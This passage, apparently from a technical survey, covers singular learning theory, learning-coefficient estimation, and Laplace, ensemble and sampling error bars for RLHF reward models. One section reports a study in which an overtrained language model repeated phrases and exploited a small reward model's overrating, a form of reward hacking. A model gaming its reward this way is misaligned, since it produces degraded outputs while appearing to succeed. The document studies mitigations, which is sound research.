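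It can take a lot of data to tell the two cases apart. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (Wei and Lau, 2023) plots posteriors for the network $a\tanh(bx)$. When the true $a$ and $b$ are both nonzero, this network's Fisher information is invertible at the true parameters, unlike the product model's, so the posterior must eventually look Gaussian there. In the plots, it was still far from Gaussian after 5,000 observations.

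### Comparisons with exact evidence

Rao (2026), in *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models*, compared approximate and exact evidence in linear regressions with $d=6$ coefficients, of which the data could inform only $r$ combinations. In these models $\lambda=r/2$, and the exact evidence has a closed formula. The approximation, which Rao calls Laplace/BIC, uses the penalty $\tfrac d2\log n$ and should therefore underestimate the log evidence by $\tfrac{d-r}{2}\log n$. The table gives the slope of each approximation's error against $\log n$ in one representative run:

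| Informed combinations $r$ | Expected slope with $d/2$ | Measured slope with $d/2$ | Measured slope with λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | −2.50 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −2.0 | −1.97 | 0.03 |
| 3 | −1.5 | −1.49 | 0.01 |
| 4 | −1.0 | −0.98 | 0.03 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −0.44 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

With $r=1$ and 400 observations, a slope of −2.5 is 15 units of log evidence, enough to reject a good model decisively. But the posterior in this experiment is exactly Gaussian, because the model is linear with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior. A Laplace approximation that used the actual curvature, including the prior's, would give the exact evidence. The experiment therefore shows that it is wrong to apply a penalty of $\tfrac12\log n$ for every parameter, but it does not show that the Gaussian shape fails.

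Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, provide a test with a non-Gaussian posterior. Their model is a mixture of two unit-variance normal distributions, with the two means and the mixing weight as parameters. They simulated 200 datasets at each of several sample sizes between 50 and 100, computed the evidence by brute force, and measured the slope of twice its logarithm against $\log n$. The slope was −2.98 when the data came from two well-separated components, where the regular formula gives −3, and −1.62 when the data came from a single normal distribution, where Watanabe's theory gives −1.5.

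The same three-parameter model thus has $\lambda=\tfrac32$ for one truth and $\tfrac34$ for another, so an analyst can't know λ without knowing the truth, which the analysis is supposed to find. Plugging in an estimate does not solve this, because λ jumps at a singularity and an estimate will almost never land exactly on one. Drton and Plummer instead average the approximations for the different possible values of λ, with weights that depend on the data.

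### Estimating a local learning coefficient

Nobody can carry out the change of variables for a large network, so researchers estimate λ numerically around the trained weights $w^*$. The result is called the local learning coefficient because it describes only the volume of good weights near $w^*$.

The estimate rests on a relation between λ and temperature. Raise the likelihood to a power $\beta<1$, which flattens the posterior as heating would. By Watanabe's result, which Murfet and colleagues explain, the expected value of $nL_n(w)$ rises by about λ for each unit of temperature $1/\beta$. The estimate is therefore

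$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb E_\beta[L_n(w)]-L_n(w^*)\Big),$$

where the expectation is over weights drawn with density proportional to $\exp\!\big(-n\beta L_n(w)-\tfrac\gamma2\|w-w^*\|^2\big)$. The second term keeps the samples near $w^*$. For a quadratic bowl in $d$ dimensions, the formula gives $d/2$.

Researchers usually draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes small gradient steps on random batches of data and adds Gaussian noise to each step. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used typical settings. It ran eight chains of 4,000 steps from each set of weights, discarded the first 2,500 steps, and used batches of 1,024 with $n\beta=30$. The estimates took about one hour per training run on a TPU, a specialised AI chip.

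The result depends on these settings. For the product model with noise averaged out and $\gamma$ negligible, the formula gives exact values of about 0.38 with the common choice $\beta=1/\log n$ at $n=10{,}000$, and 0.29 with $n\beta=30$. Both are below the true value of 0.5 because of the multiplicity, whose contribution fades only logarithmically.

*From Global to Local* (2025) tests samplers on deep linear networks, which are products of matrices without nonlinear functions between them. The true λ is known for these networks, but nobody has equivalent values for transformers. Versions of SGLD that adapt the step size for each weight gave the best estimates. The largest tests used special weights in networks with up to about 100 million parameters. For generic weights, computing the true λ requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems, which limited that check to about 10,000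 parameters.

### WAIC

The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which Watanabe introduced in 2010, estimates the average loss on new data without needing λ. It uses samples from the posterior:

$$\mathrm{WAIC}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\mathbb E_w\big[p(y_i\mid x_i,w)\big]+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathrm{Var}_w\big[\log p(y_i\mid x_i,w)\big].$$

For a reward model, $p(y_i\mid x_i,w)$ is the probability that weights $w$ give to the choice a person made. Suppose three posterior samples give 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for one comparison. The average is 0.7, whose negative logarithm is 0.36, and the variance of the three logarithms is 0.02, so this comparison contributes 0.38. The variance term corrects for using the same data to fit and assess the model. The variances add up to about $d$ in a regular model, but to a little under 1 in the product model, which has two parameters.

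In expectation, WAIC matches the loss on new data up to an error of order $1/n^2$, in both singular and regular models. WAIC assumes independent observations, so several pairs taken from one ranking would need to count as a single observation. It also requires samples from the whole posterior, but SGLD started at one fit samples only the region near that fit. Like $\lambda/n$, WAIC applies to new comparisons of the same kind as the old ones.

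### Can finite data resolve a singularity?

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob accepts the theorems but doubts that they describe real networks, for two reasons. First, the theory holds the number of parameters fixed while the data grow without limit, so its error at realistic sample sizes could be enormous in a network with very many parameters. Second, λ depends on exact zeros, so a tiny mismatch between the architecture and the truth can remove the singularity, apart from built-in symmetries, and the asymptotic prediction then no longer applies.

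Vaintrob's main example is the approximation of a weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones, as in LoRA. The theory gives a special λ if some of the target's singular values are exactly zero and the data can clearly distinguish the others from zero. But in trained networks, most singular values roughly follow a power law, $s_i\approx i^{-\alpha}$ with α between 0.3 and 0.5. With $\alpha=0.4$, the 500th and 501st values are both about 0.083, so there is no clear cutoff below which to treat the values as zero. Vaintrob reports that the theory's prediction then gets even the rate of growth with $n$ wrong, but the essay omits the calculation.

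The product model shows both sides of this. At $n=10{,}000$ the exact complexity, with noise averaged out, depends on the true value of $ab$ as follows:

| True $ab$ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading terms | 2.4 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Exact value | 2.7 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.7 |

The leading terms jump as soon as $ab$ differs from zero, but the exact value changes smoothly. A true value of 0.01 behaves almost like zero, because 10,000 observations are barely enough to distinguish the two. A nearly singular model can therefore have a posterior that looks singular, and the Gaussian approximation can fail near a crossing as well as on it. The asymptotic formula is unreliable at intermediate values, and a network with thousands of small singular values may have most of its directions in that range.

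Wang and Yang (2026) answer part of the objection in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*. They prove upper bounds on the posterior's average loss that depend on λ instead of the parameter count and hold at finite sample sizes, not only in the limit of infinite data. They apply these bounds to low-rank matrices and ReLU networks. But an upper bound can be far above the actual error, so the result does not establish that λ predicts the error of a particular network.

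Vaintrob's essay treats $\hat\lambda$ as a useful thermodynamic quantity, similar to a heat capacity, whether or not any singularity explains it. For a trained network, it seems safer to read $\hat\lambda$ this way, as a description of how quickly the loss rises around the fit at the chosen temperature. Anyone reporting it should report the temperature too.

### Gradient descent and posterior sampling

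The theory describes a Bayesian posterior, but developers train reward models with a form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and keep one set of weights. Murfet told Filan that the step from Bayesian learning to SGD was not rigorously justified. Two later papers partly justify this step under restrictive assumptions.

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies gradient descent with equal random noise in every direction, in the limit of a small learning rate. For a loss proportional to $a^2b^2$, suppose the weights start on the $a$-axis. Noise keeps pushing $b$ slightly off zero, and the slope of the loss then pushes $a$ towards the origin, since a smaller $|a|$ reduces the loss for the same $b$. Averaged over the fast movements of $b$, the weight $a$ follows

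$$da\approx-\frac1a\,dt+\sqrt2\,dB,$$

where $B$ is Brownian motion. The pull grows without limit near the origin, so $a$ reaches the crossing and stays there. Noisy training would then favour the same weights as the posterior does. Larsson derives the candidate limit but does not prove that the process converges to it, and the noise of real SGD differs between directions. The analysis also concerns the loss on a fixed dataset. In the regression example, sampling noise makes $ab=\hat u$ the best fit, which is a hyperbola without a crossing for $a$ to fall into.

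Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, a paper at the ICLR machine learning conference, model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material. They conclude that, if SGD settles into a steady state, its distribution within a region is a tempered version of the posterior:

$$p_s(w)\propto e^{-L_n(w)/D},$$

where the diffusion coefficient $D$ depends on the local learning coefficient and on how freely SGD moves through the region. To test this, they trained many small networks on a synthetic two-dimensional dataset, grouped the solutions into clusters, and compared the share in each cluster with the share that SGLD found. The raw shares differed, but after tempering they almost coincided, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009.

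The close match is weaker evidence than it appears. Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose the length scale, which sets the tempering, to best fit the SGD results, and they used SGLD, which is only an approximation, as the posterior. Their theory covers plain SGD with large batches, and they say it is incomplete for adaptive optimisers such as Adam. A reward model trained for a single pass has probably not reached any steady state. The spread of fitted rewards across training runs therefore has no guaranteed relation to the posterior's spread.

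### Reinforcement learning and reward models

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) extends the theory from prediction to reinforcement learning. It replaces $K$ with the regret $G(w)$, the gap between the best achievable return and the return of the policy with weights $w$. The posterior is then proportional to $e^{-nG_n(w)}\pi(w)$, where $G_n$ estimates the regret from $n$ recorded trajectories. The paper proves that a local learning coefficient defined by the regret governs where this posterior concentrates.

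They tested the idea on an agent searching for cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the grid in the others. The agent first moved up and left at random, then headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese where possible, and finally went straight to the cheese. At each change of strategy, regret fell sharply and $\hat\lambda$ rose. Because the agent's reward was known throughout, the posterior represents uncertainty about the policy, not about what people want.

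No published study appears to have measured λ for a reward model trained on preferences. The estimator could be applied directly, since it needs only the Bradley–Terry loss and its gradients. The main difficulty is that the estimator assumes $w^*$ is a local minimum of the loss. If the reward model was trained for a single pass through the data, SGLD may reach lower losses nearby, and $\hat\lambda$ can then be negative, which is impossible for a true learning coefficient.

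## Fitting a Gaussian approximation to a reward model

The posterior over a reward model's weights may be far from Gaussian, but a Gaussian fitted at the trained weights can still give a sound error bar for some reward differences. For others, the error bar's width comes from the prior or from a shortcut in the calculation. How the fitting procedure treats flat directions largely determines which case applies.

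### The procedure

The Laplace approximation for a reward model takes five steps:

1. Train the model until its weights reach the peak of the posterior, $\hat\theta$.
2. Choose the weights to treat as uncertain: the linear head (the last layer), a LoRA adapter or the whole network. All other weights keep their fitted values.
3. Compute the curvature of the loss, summed over the comparisons, with respect to the uncertain weights.
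4. Add the prior precision $\lambda$ (one divided by the prior variance) to each diagonal entry, and invert the matrix to get the covariance $\Sigma$.
5. Linearise the reward around the fitted weights, $r_\theta(x,y)\approx r_{\hat\theta}(x,y)+g^\top(\theta-\hat\theta)$, where $g$ is the gradient of the reward.

The last step turns the Gaussian over weights into a Gaussian over rewards, with variances

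$$\mathrm{Var}(r_1)\approx g_1^\top\Sigma\,g_1,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(r_1-r_2)\approx(g_1-g_2)^\top\Sigma\,(g_1-g_2).$$

Developers often stop training before the weights reach the peak of the log-posterior. If the log-posterior has gradient $G$ at the fitted weights $\hat\theta$, the quadratic approximation puts the peak at $\hat\theta+\Sigma G$, where the predicted reward differs from its value at $\hat\theta$ by $g^\top\Sigma G$. Unless this shift is small compared with the predicted reward's standard deviation, the error bar has the wrong centre.

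An analyst can also easily get the prior precision wrong by a factor of the sample size, because training software usually minimises the average loss, whereas the posterior depends on the summed loss. With 1,000 comparisons, a penalty of $\tfrac{0.01}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ on the average loss corresponds to a prior precision of 10, which gives a standard deviation of 0.32 in a flat direction. An analyst who adds 0.01 to the summed curvature gets a standard deviation of 10 instead. The printed formulas in *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing error bars on reward models, use the same $\lambda$ for the penalty on the average loss and the term added to the summed curvature.

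### The Bradley–Terry Hessian

For a linear head, $r=\eta^\top\phi$, let $\Delta\phi_i$ be the winner's features minus the loser's in comparison $i$, and $p_i=\sigma(\eta^\top\Delta\phi_i)$ the probability that the model gave to the observed choice. The first derivative of the loss $-\log p_i$ is $-(1-p_i)\,\Delta\phi_i$. Differentiating again and summing gives

$$H=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\Delta\phi_i\,\Delta\phi_i^\top+\lambda I .$$

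Apart from the prior term, this is the Fisher information given earlier. Every term is positive semidefinite, so the loss is convex, and with $\lambda>0$ the posterior has exactly one peak.

For deeper weights, the gradient of the reward difference replaces $\Delta\phi_i$, and each comparison adds a second term, $-(1-p_i)\nabla^2(r_w-r_l)$, because the reward is not linear in those weights. This term can make the matrix indefinite, which would imply negative variances, so most software drops it. Dropping it is called the generalised Gauss–Newton approximation.

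Omitting the logistic weights $p_i(1-p_i)$ can greatly understate the uncertainty. Suppose that 1,000 pairs all differ by one unit in a single feature and that the fitted margin is 4. Then $p=0.982$, each pair contributes 0.0177, and the total information is 17.7. The standard deviation of the coefficient is $1/\sqrt{17.7}=0.24$. Without the weights, the total information would be 1,000 and the standard deviation would be 0.03.

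The larger figure is correct. A margin of 4 implies about 18 upsets in 1,000 votes, and the number of upsets is the only information about the size of the margin. That number has a standard deviation of about 4 by chance alone, whereas an error bar of 0.03 would require knowing the upset rate to within one per thousand.

*RewardUQ* nevertheless leaves the weights out. They change whenever the head changes, so someone who keeps adding comparisons would have to recompute the whole sum each time. It follows Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), who include the weights in the theoretical algorithm of *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* but omit them in practice. Since $p(1-p)$ is at most 0.25, the unweighted standard deviation is too small by a factor of at least 2 wherever the data outweigh the prior. *RewardUQ* multiplies its error bars by an adjustable constant, which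 can correct a factor shared by all pairs. But the factor is 2 for evenly matched pairs and 7.5 at a margin of 4, so no single constant corrects both.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) updates a Gaussian after each comparison and keeps the weights, so lopsided comparisons barely change its model.

### Error bars on single rewards and on differences

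Now add a constant feature, equal to 1 for every response, to the head in the last example, and set the prior precision to 0.01. The constant cancels from every feature difference, so its coefficient keeps its prior variance of 100. This adds a standard deviation of 10 to each reward and nothing to the difference between two rewards. For responses whose other feature is 1 and 0, the fitted rewards differ by 4:

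| Quantity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Either reward alone | 10.0 |
| Their difference, from the joint covariance | 0.24 |
| Their difference, if the analyst treats the errors as independent | 14.1 |

An interval for each reward would suggest that the data cannot separate the two responses, although the difference between their rewards is about 17 standard deviations from zero. *RewardUQ* defines a prediction as confident only if the two responses' intervals do not overlap, so a constant feature could make every prediction count as unconfident. Das and colleagues instead use $\sqrt{\Delta\phi^\top H^{-1}\Delta\phi}$, the standard deviation of the difference.

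A constant can also hide differences in uncertainty between responses. Suppose the constant gives every response a standard deviation of 10, and one response has an additional standard deviation of 1 from its other features. Its total standard deviation is then $\sqrt{101} \approx 10.05$, so subtracting the standard deviation from each reward would penalise this response by only 0.05 more than the rest, whereas subtracting the variance would penalise it by 1 more.

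The obvious remedy is to leave out the constant, as Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) do in *Reviving The Classics*. This is not enough if one of the language model's features depends only on the prompt. That feature's coefficient is as undetermined as the constant's, and a feature value of 3 would add a standard deviation of 30 to the reward. Shen and colleagues also allow comparisons between responses to different prompts, which help determine such a coefficient, and found that these comparisons made labelling more efficient.

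### What each choice does in a flat direction

The earlier length-and-quality model shows the effect of each choice in the procedure. It scores a response as $w_1\times\text{length}+w_2\times\text{quality}$, and length equals quality throughout the training data. In this example, the fitted weights are 0.5 each, and the data contain 1,000 comparisons in which one response leads by one unit on both features, so each comparison has a margin of 1 and a logistic weight of 0.197. The table gives the standard deviation of the reward for two responses that both score 1.5.

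| Approximation | Length 3, quality 0 | Length 1.5, quality 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both weights uncertain, $\lambda=1$ | 2.12 | 0.11 |
| The same with $\lambda=4$ | 1.07 | 0.11 |
| $\lambda=1$, without the logistic weights | 2.12 | 0.05 |
| $\lambda=1$, diagonal of the curvature only | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Feature frozen at (length + quality)/2, uncertain head | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The first row is correct for a standard normal prior. In general, the posterior variance along an eigenvector of the data's curvature with eigenvalue $e$ is $1/(e+\lambda)$, so a flat direction keeps the prior variance of $1/\lambda$. An easy way to check which error bars come from the prior is to quadruple $\lambda$ and recompute them without refitting. Those that halve come from the prior, and those that barely change come from the data.

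Keeping only the diagonal of the matrix makes the error bar on the long, worthless response ten times too narrow. Each weight on its own affects the fit, so both diagonal entries are large, and only the off-diagonal entries show that changes in the two weights can cancel. The full matrix is impractical for a large network, so people use approximations like this one, which can hide the direction the analyst needs to find.

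In the last row, the network has learned to average length and quality, and the analyst treats this average as known. The data determine its single coefficient well, so both responses get the same small error bar. Freezing weights means conditioning on their fitted values, which cannot increase the variance of the reward in a joint Gaussian.

Even the term $\lambda I$ depends on how the software stores the weights. If the stored weights are $\theta=T\phi$, where $\phi$ now denotes rescaled weights, an equal-variance prior on $\phi$ gives $\theta$ a covariance proportional to $TT^\top$. *σTransfer* (2026) rescales the weights by the network's width so that a prior chosen on a small network carries over to a larger one. Under its assumptions, the covariance of a last-layer Laplace approximation then approaches a stable limit as the network gets wider. An analyst still has to choose the prior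 variance on the small network.

### Sampling weights or linearising

Drawing weights from the Gaussian and running the actual network with each draw usually works much worse than linearising, because the draws leave the curves of equivalent weights, as in the earlier network with two weights.

In a large network, a single draw can be far from the curve. With 40,000 flat directions and a prior standard deviation of 1 in each, the draw's null-space component has a length of about 200.

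Roy and colleagues tested this on image classifiers with 44,000 weights for the two MNIST datasets and 270,000 weights for CIFAR-10. All three datasets have ten classes, so random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

| Accuracy on test images | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled weights, actual network | 14.6% | 9.8% | 71.7% |
| Sampled weights, linearised network | 92.6% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
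| Laplace diffusion, actual network | 98.7% | 90.6% | 90.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the ordinary Gaussian gave meaningful samples only after the prior precision was raised, which partly explains its better score there. A high enough precision prevents the misfit but also shrinks the predicted uncertainty to almost nothing.

Their remedy, Laplace diffusion, replaces the single Gaussian draw with many small random steps and recomputes the curvature after each one, so that the path can follow the curved geometry. A linearised Laplace approximation corresponds to taking one such step, which explains why linearising avoids much of the problem but not all of it. The covariance still depends on which of many equivalent weight settings training found, as in the earlier example of the two versions of the small LoRA adapter.

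The diffusion in the table moves only in directions that change the training predictions. This is a drawback for a reward model. In the length-and-quality example, such steps would never alter $w_1-w_2$, and the long, worthless response would get an error bar of 0.11. (On images, the diffusion did detect unfamiliar inputs better than the linearised approximation did, so the loss may be smaller in a network whose curvature changes from point to point.)

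A doctoral thesis, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026), does the opposite, giving every null direction a variance of 1 and every other direction a variance of 0. This develops the null-space method described earlier. In the example, the long response would get 2.12 and the typical one 0. The thesis derives this distribution as an exact posterior, under assumptions it describes as extreme. When human votes are noisy, an approximation needs to include the uncertainty from both kinds of direction, as the linearised Laplace approximation with a full curvature matrix does.

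### Laplace approximations on LoRA adapters

A full curvature matrix is usually too large to compute for more than the head. For the earlier rank-8 adapter, which has 65,536 trainable weights, the covariance would have 4.3 billion entries. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes two approximations that make the calculation feasible in Laplace-LoRA, a method Adam Yang and colleagues published in 2024. Laplace-LoRA replaces the exact curvature with the Fisher information and approximates each linear layer's Fisher separately as a Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs.

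Even these factors take so much memory that Laplace-LoRA has to compress them further with a truncated singular value decomposition, as Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*. Laplace-LoRA also needs a backward pass for every new input to get the gradient $g$.

Treating layers separately discards the correlations between them. An adapter's two factors act as successive linear layers, so the flat direction between them disappears from the approximate matrix. In the smallest adapter, the score is $ab\,x$. If $a=b=1$ and the data provide information $c$ about the product $ab$, the full matrix gives the product a variance of about $1/c$, but separate blocks give $2/c$, which makes the error bar 41% too wide. When the ambiguity between layers is real, the error bar is too narrow instead, as with the diagonal approximation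 above. Roy and colleagues warn that diagonal and block-diagonal approximations break the invariance that their explanation relies on, so the good results for linearised networks with full matrices may not carry over to these approximations.

### Laplace-LoRA reward models and best-of-N selection

In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) set out to be the first to apply Laplace-LoRA to language reward models, to see whether its error bars could limit overoptimisation. One of their reinforcement-learning runs illustrates the problem. When asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community, the overtrained language model repeated phrases such as "ensure quality and quality". The reward model scored the response at 7.1, while a larger reference model scored it at −0.9.

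A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA reward model, trained on human preferences, served as the "gold" standard in place of human labellers. It labelled pairs of responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia language model. The group trained a 70-million-parameter reward model on these labels through a rank-8 adapter, then fitted the Gaussian to the adapter's weights. They drew 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and selected the best of N by predicted reward, with or without subtracting a multiple of its standard deviation or variance.

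With the plain reward model, the gold score of the selected responses eventually fell as N grew. Penalizing uncertainty gave considerably better gold scores. The variance and standard-deviation penalties performed similarly, though variance was perhaps slightly better, and the standard-deviation penalty deteriorated more at large multiples. An ensemble of separately trained reward models also did much better than the single model, and adding Laplace variances to the ensemble improved it further. The paper reports all of these results as curves. Its conclusion also mentions a benefit in reinforcement learning, but the results section covers only best-of-N.

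This is reasonable evidence that the variance was larger on responses that the small model overrated, but it does not establish that the error bars had the right width, because the group tried a range of multipliers. They used the variance of each reward on its own, so any undetermined constant would have entered the penalty. They also trained the reward model without weight decay and included the prior only when computing the covariance, so the Gaussian was not centred on the peak of the posterior that its width described.

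A further problem with the combined ensemble is that Yang and colleagues treat its members as independent, which divides the variance of their average by the number of members. Five reward models would then have an error bar 2.2 times narrower than one model's, even if all five were trained on the same comparisons. The formula also ignores how much the members' predictions differ.

Later work has used other methods for the same goal. For example, *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats the reward itself as random and infers its distribution from a few demonstrations supplied with the prompt, which avoids computing a curvature matrix over the weights.

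### Choosing comparisons with a last-layer Gaussian

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, used the Gaussian to decide which pairs of responses to label. They computed the exact Hessian for the head of a Pythia-70M reward model, which has only about 512 weights. They pick a promising response by sampling from the Gaussian, then choose a rival. A setting $\alpha$ controls whether the rival is a strong candidate ($\alpha=1$) or the response whose chance of losing to the first is most uncertain ($\alpha=0$). They used another reward model, PairRM, in place of a human judge.

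| Accuracy on unseen pairs | 1,400 labelled pairs (mean of 3 runs) | 3,500 labelled pairs (1 run) |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 56.1% | 54.9% |
| $\alpha=0$ | 59.6% | 58.7% |
| $\alpha=0.5$ | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| $\alpha=1$ | 59.3% | 63.5% |

Every setting beat random selection, but the larger experiment gives little support to the error bars. Its best result came from $\alpha=1$, which ignores the variance when choosing the rival, and the setting that relied most on the variance did worst of the five tested. With 1,000 test pairs, chance alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The Gaussian also covered only the head, while training changed the last two layers, or about 6 million weights, so the features moved each time the model learned from a new batch of 200 labels. Cercola and colleagues measured accuracy but not calibration, so their result doesn't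 show how much uncertainty the Gaussian left out by treating the features as fixed.

### Comparisons of Bayesian adapters

Several methods train a distribution over adapter weights directly instead of computing curvature after the fact. This approach, variational inference, adjusts the means and variances by gradient descent so that sampled adapters fit the data while the distribution stays close to the prior. The methods differ in which part of the adapter they treat as random:

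| Method | Random part | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| BLoB | The factor $A$ | About 40% more trainable parameters than LoRA |
| BaLoRA | The factor $A$, with noise that depends on the input | The layer's output is exactly Gaussian |
| ScalaBL | One number per rank component, between $B$ and $A$ | About 1,000 additional parameters for a 7-billion-parameter model |
| Bayesian-LoRA | Both factors, with a learned nonlinear transformation | Non-Gaussian shapes |

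*BaLoRA* (2026) gets an exact Gaussian because the layer is linear in $A$ once $B$ is fixed. Fixing $B$ also removes the freedom to change the factors without changing their product, provided that the columns of $B$ are linearly independent. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) adds a transformation because a plain Gaussian may be too restrictive. Samplawski and colleagues designed ScalaBL to save memory and applied it to a 32-billion-parameter model.

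When both factors are random, their product is not Gaussian, and every draw is a matrix of limited rank. Toure and Stephens (2026) prove in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* that such a distribution has no density on the space of all weight matrices, and show how the shared factors make the matrix entries correlated. They call the distribution "singular" because it lacks this density, and explicitly distinguish this usage from Watanabe's.

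*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* compared many of these approaches on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and on related models that also read images. Its results are mixed for Bayesian methods in general and poor for Laplace-LoRA in particular:

- On a standard question-answering test, a plain adapter with temperature scaling, which divides all the model's logits by one fitted constant, was about as well calibrated as the best Bayesian adapters.
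- Bayesian methods gave better uncertainty estimates on small training sets, but the advantage vanished as the sets grew.
- When noise degraded medical images, the Bayesian adapters were less confident in their wrong answers than a plain adapter. Temperature scaling again did about as well.
- When the model's uncertainty decided which examples to label next, starting from ten, all the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA assigned higher probability to the correct test answers than the non-Bayesian adapters did.

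According to the benchmark, the last result occurred because so few examples give a poor estimate of the curvature. In the same tests, Laplace-LoRA's memory use grew much faster with model size than any other method's.

None of these tests involved a reward model, and the success of temperature scaling means less for a reward model than for a question-answering system. Dividing every reward by the same constant can make the predicted preference rates match the observed ones, but it leaves the ranking of responses unchanged and cannot identify a response that the model overrates. The benchmark cannot show whether a Bayesian adapter that only ties with temperature scaling on calibration would still help with selection.

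### When a last-layer Gaussian is legitimate

For a linear head, the classical theory can justify the Gaussian if the Bradley–Terry model is right and the data contain enough votes on both sides. The features must also stay fixed while the analyst fits the head. They can come from a language model that was not trained on these comparisons, or a developer can train the network on one set of comparisons and fit a fresh head on another, so that the features don't depend on the second set. In the first case, the choice of language model matters, because *RewardUQ* found that heads on frozen features benefited significantly when the underlying model had already learned reward modelling.

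With fixed features the loss is convex, so the analyst can reach the true peak even if the original network was trained for only one pass over the data. The Hessian for 4,096 features has 16.8 million entries and takes about 134 megabytes in double precision, so the analyst doesn't need to approximate it by its diagonal or drop the logistic weights.

The question must also concern a feature difference in the span of the training differences $\Delta\phi_i$. The earlier formula for the part of a prediction that the data do not constrain can check this, with feature differences in place of gradients. Outside the span, the standard deviation cannot fall below a level set by the prior.

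An example that Das and colleagues use to criticise random labelling shows how misleading that floor can be. For 999 of 1,000 prompts, the feature difference between the two responses is $(1,0)$. For the one odd prompt, it is $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. Under the true weights, the first response is better by 6.9 for every prompt. If people label 100 prompts at random, there is at least an 80% chance that they miss the odd one and choose the first response every time. The data then contain no information about the second weight. With a standard normal prior, the Gaussian approximation predicts a difference of −1.7 for the odd prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.9, so the prediction has the wrong sign and is more than nine standard deviations from the truth. The standard deviation is still larger than the 0.5 for the other prompts, so a rule that labels the most uncertain pair next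 would pick the odd prompt.

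## Using ensembles and posterior sampling instead

A Gaussian fitted at one set of weights can describe the posterior only near those weights. Ensembles and posterior sampling instead generate several reward models, score a response with each one and report the standard deviation of the scores. This spread measures the posterior's width only if the models are draws from the posterior. Markov chain sampling is designed to produce such draws, but it takes a lot of compute. The spread of an ensemble depends partly on the random weights its members started from.

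### Procedures and costs

To build a full ensemble, a developer trains several reward models separately, often five, and varies the random starting weights, the order of the data or the sample of comparisons. Five models need five times as much compute to train and run as one, and five times as much storage. If each model has 7 billion parameters at two bytes per parameter, the five take up 70 gigabytes.

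Members can also share most of the network. *RewardUQ* describes an ensemble in which each member has its own LoRA adapter and linear head on a common backbone. A rank-8 adapter on two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers has about 4.2 million weights, so five of them add only 42 megabytes. Scoring a response still takes five passes through the network, because each adapter changes the inputs to all later layers. An ensemble whose members differ only in their linear heads needs less memory and compute, because each head adds 4,096 weights and all the heads can use the features from a single pass.

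Dropout needs only one network. At each training step, it sets randomly chosen activations to zero. A developer who leaves it on at prediction time and scores the response under many random masks gets a spread of scores. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) applies dropout only to the last layer, so each new mask requires recomputing only that layer.

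Subspace methods write the weights as $\theta=\theta_*+Az$, where $\theta_*$ is a fitted set of weights and $z$ has far fewer entries than $\theta$, and infer a posterior over $z$. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, $z$ has 200 entries. The columns of $A$ are either random directions or the main directions in which the weights moved during a short training run.

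Markov chain samplers move the weights at random so that the share of time they spend in each region matches its posterior probability. Langevin sampling takes gradient steps with added noise. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the weights as the position of a ball on the loss surface. It gives the ball a random push, follows its path for many gradient steps, then accepts or rejects the end point to correct for numerical error. Each of these steps needs the gradient over the whole dataset, so people often sample only the last layer.

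### Ensemble spread and starting weights

In the earlier length-and-quality example, gradient descent never changes $w_1-w_2$, so each ensemble member keeps the difference it started with. If the starting weights are independent with standard deviation $s$, their difference has standard deviation $\sqrt2\,s$. After training, $w_1+w_2=1$ for every member, so the response with length 3 and quality 0 has

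$$r=1.5+1.5\,(w_1-w_2),\qquad \mathrm{SD}(r)=1.5\sqrt2\,s=2.12\,s .$$

With $s=1$, the spread is 2.12, the same as the posterior's width under a standard normal prior. With $s=0.01$, it is 0.02. The starting scale therefore acts as a prior, although developers usually choose it to make training stable. Small values are common. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* draws each head weight from a Gaussian with variance $1/(d+1)$, where $d$ is the number of features. For 4,096 features, the standard deviation is 0.016, which would make the spread in the example 0.03.

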